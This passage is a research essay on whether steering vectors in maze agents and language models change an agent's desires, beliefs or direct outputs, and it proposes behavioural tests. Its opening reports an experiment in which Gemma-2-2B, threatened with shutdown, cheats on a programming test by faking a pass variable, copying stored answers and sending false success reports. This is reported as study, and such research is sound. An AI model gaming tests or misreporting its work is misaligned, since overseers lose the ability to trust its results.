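If "calm" and "desperate" controlled a desire to cheat, they should affect cheating in the same direction from one task to the next. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post by an independent researcher, describes a test on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. The model has failed a programming test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can cheat. The table shows how often it did so in three versions of the task when the researcher steered with a combination of "calm" and "confident":

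| Way to cheat | Vectors subtracted | No steering | Vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a variable that fakes a pass | 4% | 26% | 44% |
| Copy a stored answer | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Send a false report of success | Not tested | 56% | 43% |

Adding the vectors increased cheating in the first version and reduced it in the others. In the second version, subtracting them also reduced cheating. A vector that encoded a goal of cheating, or of not cheating, seems unlikely to have these effects. The vectors may instead change something that affects cheating differently in each version, such as how sure the model is of its current plan.

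These numbers are uncertain because a language model decided which responses counted as cheating. In a related experiment, two such judges gave rates of 80% and 33% for the same unsteered responses. The researcher considers only gaps of more than about 15 percentage points reliable, and the rise from 26% to 44% is only slightly larger than that. LessWrong, the forum that hosts the post, also rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with language models. The post's result still agrees with Anthropic's finding that peaceful and relaxed vectors can make misbehaviour more likely.

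### Believing that an option is good

Even if researchers could show that the "blissful" vector leaves the model's description of an activity unchanged, the vector might still work by changing an evaluative belief, which is a belief that something is good or worth doing. People often have such beliefs without the matching desire, as when someone believes that exercise would be good for them but has no wish to do any. A vector that means "this option is good" could therefore encode an evaluative belief. The model would then act on that belief because it is already disposed to choose whatever it registers as good, and its choices would be the same as if the vector encoded a desire.

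*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the current approach is likely to complete the task. Steering along this direction changes how confident the model is and how often it goes back to try something else. The signal has features of both a belief and a goal. It is a prediction that can be wrong, but it predicts success, and the model seems to use it to decide whether to continue.

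Gilg and colleagues have evidence about one kind of evaluative belief. They had Gemma process responses that carried out 500 harmful tasks and a harmless counterpart for each. In Gemma's default helpful persona, its preference vector was less active for the harmful tasks than for the harmless ones, by 4.52 points on average. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, the vector was more active for the harmful tasks, by 1.15 points. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text did not show this reversal.

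If the vector represented moral goodness, it should not have reversed, because a villain can know that a plan is wrong. A representation of desire should reverse, but so should a representation of what the character believes is good by its own standards. The vector also separates true statements from false ones, and Gilg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Wang that found a single axis controlling judgments of both value and truth in another model. Perhaps these vectors represent something like general approval, which covers both "that's right" and "let's do that".

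One might hope to avoid the problem by saying that to desire something just *is* to believe that it is good. The philosopher David Lewis argued against a precise version of this view in "Desire as Belief" (1988), and gave a simpler argument in a 1996 sequel. On the view he attacked, for any proposition A there is another proposition, "A is good", and a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as they believe that A is good. Both are measured from 0 to 1. His argument runs roughly as follows:

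1. How much an agent desires A is the average value of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Learning that A is true changes neither the values nor the weights, so it does not change the desire.
2. If the desire always equals the belief that A is good, learning A must not change that belief either. The agent must think "A is good" equally likely whether or not A is true.
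3. This must remain so whatever else the agent learns, but some evidence would make it false.

For example, suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four possibilities: A is true and good, true but not good, good but not true, and neither. The probability that A is good is 1/2, and learning that A is true would not change it. The agent then learns that the last possibility is false. The other three now have a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability that A is good rises to 2/3. If the agent then learns that A is true, the probability that A is good falls back to 1/2. This last step should not have changed the agent's desire for A, but it did change the belief that A is good, so the desire and the belief cannot be the same thing.

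The philosopher Huw Price replied in "Defending Desire-as-Belief" (1989) that Lewis had chosen the wrong belief, and that the desire for A should match the probability that A is good *given that A is true*. In the example, this probability starts at 1/2 and stays there after the agent rules out the last possibility and after the agent learns A, so the conflict disappears. Price's version also suits choosing, since someone deciding whether to do something wants to know how good it would be if they did it. A defender of the usual distinction can still say that such an agent has one fixed desire, for whatever is good, and many beliefs about what that is.

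Lewis's argument is about ideally rational agents, and a language model may not separate its evaluations from its motives as clearly as his proof requires. If a single signal serves as both, there may be no fact about which one a vector changed. If they are separate, a model could rate an option as better and still not choose it, as people do with exercise. A vector that raised the model's rating of an activity without changing its choices would be good evidence of an evaluative belief without a desire.

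## Which pattern of results would favour a desire reading

Researchers still have no established method for deciding whether an artificial agent has a particular goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. To interpret a steering result, researchers need conditions in which the desire, world-model and command readings predict different results.

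Psychologists studying learned helplessness went decades without an experiment that could separate two explanations of it. Dogs that had received uncontrollable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs may have learned that nothing they did made a difference, or passivity may be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals with some control learn to suppress. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended their own shocks by turning a wheel. The first explanation predicted that these rats would cope well later, because they had learned nothing harmful. The second predicted that they would become passive, because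 they had lost the means of suppressing passivity, and they did.

### With the cheese and without it

The model of the cheese-seeking agent suggests a similar test. In that model, the agent goes to the cheese with probability σ(*p*·*u* − *c*), where *p* is its credence that the cheese is there, *u* = 4 is the weight it puts on cheese, and *c* = 3 is the pull of the alternative. A researcher adds the vector when the cheese is in the maze, then removes the cheese and adds the same vector again. The probabilities of going to the cheese's square are:

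| What the vector does | Cheese present | Cheese absent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no vector) | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Raises the credence (to 1 if present, to 0.95 if absent) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Doubles the weight on cheese | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Adds 3.6 just before the choice | 0.99 | 0.69 |

A vector that changes the credence has most of its effect when there is no cheese, and one that changes the weight when there is some, because the model multiplies the two numbers. When the cheese is in plain view, the credence can rise only from 0.95 to 1, which adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to the value inside σ, while doubling the weight adds 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. Without the cheese, raising the credence from 0.05 to 0.95 adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while doubling the weight adds only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 because the credence is so low. A command adds the same amount in both conditions.

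The test works only if the vector increases the credence or the weight. A vector that reduces either one can stop the agent from going to cheese that is present, but it has little effect when the cheese is absent. In that case, cutting the credence to zero would lower the probability from 0.06 to 0.05, and so would halving the weight. Mini and colleagues would therefore have learned little about which reading was right by subtracting the cheese vector in mazes without cheese.

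The addition experiments are more useful. Adding the cheese vector when the maze contained cheese had almost no effect, and setting the cheese-tracking channels by hand sent the mouse to squares with no cheese. These results match the row for a raised credence, but they come from different interventions. A proper test would use the same vector with and without cheese in the maze.

A ceiling effect could hide the crossover. If the alternative had no pull (*c* = 0), the agent would already go to visible cheese with a probability of 0.98. Raising the credence would leave this at 0.98, and doubling the weight would raise it to more than 0.99. A researcher could easily miss that difference in a hundred trials. Making the alternative attractive enough that the unsteered agent is nearly undecided would solve this problem, unless the weight itself were already at its maximum, in which case a vector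 for wanting cheese would have no effect in either condition.

A vector that changes both the weight and the credence could also look like a command. Suppose it doubles the weight and raises any credence below 0.5 to 0.5. The value inside σ then rises from 0.8 to 4.6 with cheese present, and from −2.8 to 1 with cheese absent. Both increases are 3.8, as they would be if the vector pushed the agent directly. A researcher could tell the two apart by adding a third condition, in which the cheese is blurred until the unsteered agent's credence is 0.5. A command would still add 3.8 there, but the mixed vector would add only 4 × 0.5 = 2.

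Finally, an agent that wants something absent may go looking for it. Well-fed mice with active hunger neurons dug where their food had been. The model covers only whether an agent goes to one particular place, so a researcher should count visits to that place, not general activity. This is easier in an environment the agent can see all at once, since there is nowhere left to search.

### Other uses of the same information

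If a vector changes only what an agent wants, the agent should still be able to use what it knows about the object for other purposes. For instance, researchers could train a mouse to find water by turning left at the cheese. If subtracting the vector stops the mouse from perceiving the cheese, the mouse should miss the turn, but if it only removes the desire for cheese, the mouse should still turn left. A vector that directly causes a particular movement should interfere whenever the task requires a different movement, regardless of the cheese's role in the task.

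With a language model, the second use can be a report. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of test when they asked whether a request could cause harm. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check for objects in pictures. It replaces the part of an activation that points along one concept's vector with an equal amount of another concept's vector, then checks whether the model identifies the second object instead of the first. An edit that passes this check could serve as a standard for comparison. If a supposed desire vector affects choices and reports in the same way as such an edit, it is probably changing perception too.

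Researchers can also read an agent's picture of its surroundings from its activations. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, navigate grids written out as text, and trained probes to reconstruct each grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Researchers could make the same comparison while steering an agent. If a vector moves the goal in the reconstructed grid and the agent's moves suit the new position, that supports the world-model reading. If the reconstructed grid stays the same and the agent goes elsewhere, that supports the desire and command readings.

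The method is not yet precise enough to rely on. The probes located the agent and the goal only roughly, so some wrong moves would fit the reconstructed grid by chance. Over all moves, the agent's choices usually fitted the true grid better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues edited activations to change where the model represented the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they edited all the layers at once. This suggests that the information a probe reads at one layer may not be what guides the agent.

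A system may also keep more than one record of the same fact. There is evidence that some models refuse on the basis of a narrower harm signal than the one behind their moral judgments. A vector could similarly change the record that guides action but not the one behind the report, so that a changed belief looks like a changed desire. A changed desire could also look like a changed belief. A mouse that wants cheese badly enough may stop to eat it and never reach the water, even though it sees the cheese clearly. Putting the cheese behind glass would help by keeping it visible as a landmark but out of reach, provided that the mouse understands it can't get through the glass.

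### Changing the route

A researcher can block the usual path or rearrange the controls and see whether the steered agent still reaches the same target. The agent should find another way there on both the desire reading and the world-model reading, since an agent that wrongly believes there is cheese in a corner will also walk round a wall to get to it. It should keep making the old movement only on the command reading. A desire vector must therefore pass this test, but passing doesn't distinguish a desire from a false belief.

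Shih and colleagues show how to run the test carefully. When they changed the next move after flipping the bit in a model's record, the answer that suited the new combination beat the answer that suited the other move by 57 percentage points in one version of the task and 68 in the other. Activations taken from another run might carry that run's next answer along with its state, so to rule out copying, they chose runs whose next answer would be wrong in the new context. In the first version, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and the copied answer in 20%. For a maze agent, the equivalent precaution is to copy activations from a maze where the route to the target starts with a different turn.

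Failing the test is harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to find the new route. GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97% of the time on 7×7 grids but only 79% on 15×15 grids, which doesn't mean it cared less about the goal on larger grids. Arghal and colleagues also tried reflecting the grid, rotating it, transposing it (exchanging its rows and columns) and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. They would suit a steering experiment well, because each one alters the moves the agent needs without making the route harder to find.

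### What the agent will give up

Someone who wants a thing more will usually accept a higher cost to get it. In the model, suppose that each extra step costs the agent 0.1 and that *n* pieces of cheese lie at the end of the path. The agent is undecided when *n*·*p*·*u* − *c* equals 0.1 times the number of extra steps. With the cheese in view, the longest detour it will accept is:

| What the vector does | One piece | Two pieces | Steps for the second piece |
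|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no vector) | 8 | 46 | 38 |
| Raises the credence to 1 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Doubles the weight on cheese | 46 | 122 | 76 |
| Adds 3.6 just before the choice | 44 | 82 | 38 |

With a single piece of cheese, a stronger desire and a command look almost the same. The last column shows the difference, because doubling the weight doubles the number of steps each additional piece is worth, while a command adds a fixed bonus however much cheese there is. The new rate should also stay constant, so a third piece should be worth another 76 steps. If the researcher charges tolls instead of steps, the number of tolls the agent will pay for each piece should double too.

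A false belief can also produce this pattern. If the vector made the agent see each piece of cheese as two, the agent would still walk 76 steps for each real piece. The researcher would need a separate check on how much cheese the agent registers, such as a report or a probe. In the hunger experiments, the mice's willingness to poke a sensor for pellets left a similar doubt, which the neurons' natural activity helped to resolve.

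The test is also difficult to apply to language models because it is unclear what counts as a burden to them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures effort by the number of tokens a model produces, including its reasoning, but acknowledges that effort may be more complicated. Writing a long answer is no burden to a model that is indifferent to length. A researcher should first confirm that the unsteered model avoids the supposed burden when nothing is at stake. Even then, the trade-off rate may be unsteady for reasons unrelated to steering. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites earlier work that found irregular boundaries in how language models trade money against comfort.

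A model may also prefer an outcome without working any harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake favoured entries written for a high-ranked outcome over entries for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

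The models could have done better. When the prompt directly urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also seem to have noticed what the sponsor would fund, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which the prompt named no cause. The models may still want some outcomes, since they may not have believed that a sponsor would really pay. But the experiment shows that choices between two options are a poor guide to what a model will work for. The "blissful" vector and Gilg and colleagues' preference vector changed such choices. A separate test is needed to find out whether either would make a model write a better essay for the sake of the steered outcome.

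### Spoiling the outcome and breaking the link

Animal psychologists have two standard tests of whether an action is goal-directed, both from work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* adopts their definition, which says that a goal-directed action depends on knowledge of what the action causes and on the current value of that outcome. Each test changes one of these two factors.

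The first test is devaluation. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical version. Rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets them have their fill of one reward. Finally, the rats get both levers, but neither delivers anything, so they can't learn during the test that one reward has become less pleasant. They press more on the lever for the reward they haven't had their fill of.

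The second test breaks the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the reward starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses. The animal then presses less, although it likes the reward as much as before.

Both tests can be applied to a steering vector. Suppose a researcher devalues cheese completely, so that *u* = 0 and the agent's probability of going to it is 0.05. Adding a vector that raises the credence to 1 should now make no difference, because the cheese has no value to the agent. A vector that adds 4 to the weight should bring the probability back to 0.69, and a command that adds 3.6 should raise it to 0.65. An effect that survives devaluation therefore counts against the world-model reading. If the effect disappears, that is weaker evidence for the reading, because a vector that *multiplies* the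 weight would also have no effect when the weight is zero.

A second design uses the vector as the change in value. Two copies of an agent learn to press levers for pellets and sugar, with the levers swapped in the second copy. The researcher then adds a vector that supposedly encodes a desire for pellets and lets the agents choose without delivering either reward. If the vector encodes that desire, each copy should press its pellet lever more. If the vector instead triggers a press of the left lever, or makes the left lever seem more likely to deliver a reward, both copies should press the left one. This test can't distinguish a desire for pellets from a belief that pellets are especially good, because that belief would also make each copy press its pellet lever more.

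Delivering pellets whether or not the agent presses the lever helps to distinguish wanting pellets from believing that the lever produces them. The agent should stop pressing if the vector only makes it want pellets more, but keep pressing if the vector maintains a belief that pressing is necessary or drives the pressing directly.

#### Keys with nothing to open

An agent with fixed weights has to be able to see or read that the outcome has lost its value. Arghal and colleagues tested this by making a key useless. GPT-OSS-20B collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to the goal, but in 17% of runs when they removed the door. So whether the model collected the key depended mostly on whether it needed the key to reach the goal.

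The model's tendency to move towards the key did not depend entirely on there being a door. Without one, fewer than 3% of its moves were wrong, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas an indifferent agent would have done so in about half. It also succeeded slightly less often than in the same maze without the key (71% compared with 76%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could amount to a leftover desire for keys or a mistaken belief that there is a door somewhere, and the same ambiguity arises with a steering vector.

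The agent in Heist did much worse on this test. Even unsteered, it nearly always went for the blue key first in a maze where no key was useful. If a vector switches it from one key to another in that maze, the switch can't depend on the agent judging the new key useful there, unless the agent registers a lock that isn't there.

#### When devaluation misleads

Animals can fail a devaluation test for several reasons besides lacking the relevant desire. One is habit, in which a cue triggers the response whatever the outcome is now worth. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less for a devalued outcome after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training. However, Schulz and Scheuber note that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people by overtraining them and failed each time, so the maze mouse's 200 million training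 steps are not a reliable sign that it acts from habit.

An agent may keep responding for an outcome that has lost its value because a habit overrides its knowledge, or because it doesn't know which response earns which outcome. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for devalued outcomes, and they also knew less about what each response earned. Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to separate these explanations in an artificial agent. Researchers would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer, devalue the outcome, test both copies without feedback, and separately test what each copy knows about which response earns which outcome. They would then silence the pathway from cue to response. If a habit was overriding the agent's knowledge, this should make the agent sensitive to the outcome's value again.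 The method works only in a network where researchers can distinguish that pathway from the rest.

A real change in motivation can also have no effect on behaviour at first. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment by Balleine in which well-fed rats learned to press a lever for a food they had never had before. When Balleine made some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the well-fed rats unless they had already eaten the new food while hungry. Rats without that experience had not learned what the food was worth to a hungry rat. Similarly, a vector that creates a desire might not change how an agent pursues an outcome until the agent has experienced that outcome while steered.

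Passing the devaluation test can also mislead. An agent might store a forecast, called a successor representation, that pressing the lever leads to a pellet nine times out of ten, and multiply this by the pellet's current value whenever it chooses. If the pellet loses its value, the product falls to zero at once, so the agent passes. If the lever stops producing pellets, the stored 0.9 stays the same until the agent relearns it, so the agent fails the other test. This is a good reason to run both.

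*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) gives a stricter version of the second test for an agent that is still learning. The agent first learns that pressing a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, while "leisure" always gives 0.1. In the next 750 trials, pressing gives nothing, and leisure gives 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half. The average reward therefore falls from 0.5 to 0 for pressing and rises from 0.1 to 0.6 for leisure. The test varies the length of the first phase and measures how often the agent still presses at the end. An agent that keeps pressing gives up reward, which is what pressing used to earn.

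### Whether reaching the target teaches the agent anything

On some accounts, something is a goal because of its role in learning. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system is an agent only if it has learned to produce its outputs partly because of what they lead to later. A system trained by reinforcement learning meets this condition because its training rewards actions that make later rewards possible, whereas an image classifier does not, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next.

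One common method, Q-learning, shows how this works. The system stores an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the system's estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose that R = 0, γ = 0.9 and the current estimate for the action just taken is 2. If the action leads to a situation worth 5, the expression is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the system raises its estimate for the action even though it has received no reward yet. If the new situation is worth 0, the expression is −2, and the system lowers its estimate.

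A researcher could test for a desire by letting the agent learn something new and arbitrary while the vector is on, such as which of two unmarked doors leads to a green key. If the vector makes the agent want the key, the agent should learn to choose that door after reaching the key. If the vector makes the agent expect a key that isn't there, the agent should choose the door less often after finding nothing, unless the vector restores the false expectation each time. If the vector only drives the agent's movements, the agent should learn nothing about the doors from reaching the key.

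However, in most reinforcement learning the score comes from outside the agent, so training would strengthen whatever earns the score, regardless of what the vector made the agent want. The test needs a system that learns at least partly from its own evaluations, as Q-learning does through the term Q(*s*′, *a*′). Even a genuine motive may fail the test. The mice with artificially active hunger neurons gradually stopped working for food, apparently because eating brought no relief. A vector that stays on after the agent reaches its target could have the same effect.

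A network's inability to learn while its weights are fixed should not count against a desire reading. Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent if its outputs result from the right kind of learning in the past. The maze mouse and the Heist agent both qualify on this view. A network trained by ordinary supervised learning to copy the mouse's every move does not, even though it would behave identically. So if Butlin is right, behavioural tests cannot establish that a system has goals without some knowledge of its history. They could still show what a vector changes in a system with the right kind of history.

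### Which tests the experiments included

The table gives the reading each result favours. "Not command" means the result counts against a fixed output but fits both other readings, and "unclear" means a related experiment fits several readings. "Half run" means researchers tried only one of the two conditions.

| What researchers changed | Other uses | New route | Object present or absent | Cost | Devaluation or broken link | Learning |
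|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion neurons | World-model | Not command | Unclear | Not run | Not run | World-model |
| Hunger neurons | Not run | Not command | Unclear | Desire | Not run | Unclear |
| Stored goal code | Not run | Not command | Unclear | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Cheese vector | Not run | Not command | World-model (half run) | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Cheese-tracking channels | Not run | Not command | World-model (half run) | Not run | Not run | Not run |
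| Top-right vector | Not run | Unclear | World-model (half run) | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Offset in Heist | Not run | Unclear | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Harmfulness direction | World-model | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Refusal direction | Command | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| "Blissful" and "hostile" vectors | Not run | Not command | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
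| Task badness vector, moderate dose | Not world-model | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |

The first entry for the motion neurons comes from the monkeys' bets, which relied on the same information as their judgments. The last row is based on the steered model detecting that its tests contradicted each other.

Only the entry for the hunger neurons favours a desire outright, and even that case depends partly on how the neurons behave naturally. None of these experiments combined steering with devaluation or with a broken link, though the two-lever design needs only a small trained agent and a vector. The cheese vector has a gap in the first column for a different reason, which is that the mouse can do nothing with cheese in the maze except go to it.

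### A network with only one use for cheese

That gap raises an objection to separating the two readings at all. If the network uses information about cheese only to approach it, then registering cheese at a square and being drawn to that square may be the same state. Asking which one a vector changed would then be like asking whether a rectangle grew wider or taller when we know only the change in its area.

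The objection is right about some networks. Butlin's examples of reinforcement learning include systems that store information about actions and rewards in different ways. R-Max keeps one table of which situations follow from which actions, and another of how much reward each situation brings. Editing the first table changes what the system treats as true, and editing the second changes what it pursues, even if it never does anything except collect rewards. Q-learning stores a single estimate for each action, like the single number for attractiveness discussed earlier, so editing that estimate does not specifically change a belief or a desire.

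The two readings become indistinguishable when the network stores a single number, which is a stricter condition than having a single use. The crossover test can work with only one use, as long as the network stores two things separately, a signal that rises when cheese appears and a weight that does not, and combines them later.

The test can also help show whether a network is of this kind, because steering works by addition. Adding 3.6 to a single number for attractiveness shifts the value inside σ by 3.6 whether or not there is cheese, as a command would. A single number could produce the other patterns only with an added feature such as a maximum or a threshold. If the number had a maximum of 4 and was already at 3.8 when cheese was present, adding to it in that case would have little effect, as with a raised credence. If a unit gave no output until its input passed a threshold, and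 the cheese alone was enough to pass it, adding a modest amount would have no effect without cheese, as with a stronger desire.

Varying the coefficient would show whether there is a threshold. If the vector adds to a separate weight, the shift without cheese should be 0.05/0.95, or about a nineteenth, of the shift with cheese at every coefficient. If there is a threshold, the shift without cheese should stay at zero until the coefficient is large enough, then rise suddenly.

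Researchers could also keep the maze network's layers fixed up to the one where Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector, and train new layers after it to report which square the cheese is on, including squares where the mouse usually ignores it. If the new layers succeeded, the steered layer would hold the cheese's location separately from its pull on the mouse. If subtracting the vector then made them report that there was no cheese, the vector would be removing the location. The original later layers might still combine location and pull into one number, in which case the two readings could be distinguished at the steered layer but not in later ones.
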